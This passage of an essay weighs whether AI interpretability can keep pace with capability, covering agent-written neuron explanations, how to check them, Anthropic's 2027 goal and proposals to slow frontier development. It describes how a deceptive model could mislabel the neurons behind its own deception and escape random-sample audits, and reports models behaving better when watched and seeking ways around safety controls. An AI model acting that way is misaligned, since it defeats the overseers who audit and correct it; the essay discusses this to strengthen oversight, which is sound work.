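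Other evidence that the gap is narrowing is weaker. The study in *Science* reported that newer and larger models were easier to steer, but later studies only partly agreed. Steering a model also doesn't require much understanding of it.

### Explanations written by models

Tigges and colleagues used agents because people could not describe a large model's neurons one by one. OpenAI's 2023 project had already generated explanations of neurons automatically, and Anthropic had used a language model to label the features in Claude 3 Sonnet. Agents can now also run experiments. They can write a passage to test a guess, measure the neuron's response and revise the description.

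Automation is the most plausible way for understanding to catch up, because as models become more capable and harder to explain, they also get better at producing explanations. If the number of neurons to explain rises twentyfold while agents cut the work per explanation a hundredfold, the whole task takes a fifth as much work. This applies only to explanations that agents can produce reliably, and Anthropic's attempts to automate the grouping of features in attribution graphs fell short.

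Somebody also has to check the results, which is easier in mathematics. Zvi reports in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous open problem about prime numbers, and that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a program verifies every step. Readers still have to check that the theorem is stated correctly, but they don't have to trust the model that wrote the steps.

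A program can check only part of an explanation of a neural network. If a description predicts that a neuron will be active in a given passage, a short program can measure the activation without relying on any model's judgment. Simulation and newly written passages are good tests for the same reason. But no program can verify that "moral hesitation" is the right name for what a neuron does, or that a circuit diagram includes everything important. A second model used to judge such questions may share the first model's blind spots, especially if both come from the same developer.

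People can check a random sample of the descriptions, which protects well against carelessness. If they examine 300 and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the descriptions are wrong. Among a million descriptions, though, that still allows almost 10,000 errors. Deliberate falsification is harder to catch. If a misaligned model mislabelled only the 100 neurons involved in its own deception, out of a million, a random sample of 300 would include any of them only about 3% of the time.

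Reviewers would do better to concentrate on the descriptions that a safety argument relies on, and to test them with experiments chosen by someone other than the model that wrote the descriptions. They could also plant a known mechanism in a network and see whether the agents report it. An older or weaker model could do some of the checking, because it is less likely to be able to deceive its developers, though it may also miss more. The developer would still need people who understand the methods well enough to notice a bad experiment, because without them it would have two systems it doesn't understand instead of one.

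### Progress towards the 2027 goal

Anthropic wanted interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. That deadline is only weeks away if it means the start of 2027, but the company has another year if it means the end.

Internal readings do detect some problems, such as misconduct during the training of Claude Mythos Preview and requests for help with cyber attacks. New methods have also helped. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested neurons as detectors that need no training or labelled examples. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They worked about as well as trained methods for steering, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that other researchers had trained into open models.

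But the goal was to detect *most* problems, and the record on unexpected ones is poor. Interpretability did not reveal the most worrying behaviour of Mythos Preview, and the white-box tools in *AuditBench* did worse than more varied prompts. By late 2026, Anthropic had not publicly shown that it had met the goal, and the published evidence suggests it was not close.

Missing the goal would mean that a reliable diagnosis arrives after the systems Amodei wanted to use it on, if those appear as early as he expected. His longer forecast, of a reliable diagnosis between 2030 and 2035, could still be correct.

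Anthropic could make the goal testable by publishing a list of the serious problems found in each model, with the date each was found and the method that first revealed it. Outsiders could then calculate the share found through interpretability and see whether it was rising from one model to the next.

### Slowing capability to gain time

If understanding cannot advance fast enough, developers could slow the growth of capability. In 2025, Amodei described "a race between interpretability and model intelligence" in which partial progress still helps, because every advance in interpretability improves the chance of finding problems. On this view, extra time is valuable even if nobody ever understands a model completely.

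He went further in September 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed placing outside evaluators within AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to bringing in outside evaluators without waiting for others.

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, also thinks that frontier advances are "outpacing our understanding of the technology". In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he proposes a US standards body with federal oversight and mostly industry funding. Developers would at first voluntarily submit frontier models for review up to 30 days before release. Later, models would have to pass the body's tests, which could include looking for signs of deception, to enter the US market. If the risks became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown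 among the leading developers.

A thirty-day review period is long enough to apply existing interpretability tools. Anthropic's interpretability researchers spent several person-weeks on Opus 4.6, so a team could do a similar study in that time. To invent a method for a problem that existing tools miss, researchers need months or years in which models don't change so much that the results become obsolete.

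The strongest objection to a slowdown is that it might also delay the agents that automated interpretability depends on. If only the training of more capable models paused, the current ones would still be available, and they can already describe neurons and run experiments. The delay would be more serious if explaining today's models required more capable agents than these. A company that stops alone may also fall behind less careful competitors, which is why both Amodei and Hassabis want coordination.

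A slowdown also needs a condition for ending it. Developers could use perplexity or Epoch's index to measure how fast capability is rising, but not to determine when they understand enough to continue. They would need to agree in advance on a result, such as auditors finding a stated share of the problems planted in a current frontier model without knowing what those problems are. Otherwise, people could always argue for resuming by claiming that understanding had improved, or for waiting by pointing to what remains unexplained.

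### Does safety require full understanding?

The gap between understanding and capability matters less if developers can make models safe without understanding them completely. People use many technologies they only partly understand. Hyperdimensional gives the example of the steam engine, which worked long before scientists developed thermodynamics. A safety valve limits a boiler's pressure whether or not its maker can explain heat, and containment can similarly limit what an agent reaches, whatever its aims. Google DeepMind's interpretability team takes a related view, pursuing partial understanding that helps with specific tasks. Barez and colleagues treat the question of when mechanistic understanding is necessary as open.

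The comparison with steam is only partly reassuring. In Anthropic's tests and in the attack on Hugging Face, frontier models have done things much like behaving better when watched and looking for ways around safety controls, which boilers don't do. Engineers also learned about boilers partly from explosions, and learning that way is tolerable only if people can recover from the worst accident.

How much understanding a developer needs therefore depends on what it lets the model do. A coding agent that can change only one repository, with a person reviewing each change, can be acceptably safe even if nobody can explain its neurons, because the reviewer can undo a bad edit. If an agent runs experiments on its own successor faster than people can read the results, the developer has to rely much more on the model's aims. Behavioural tests and readings of the model's internals cannot yet establish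 those aims well enough to replace the reviewer.
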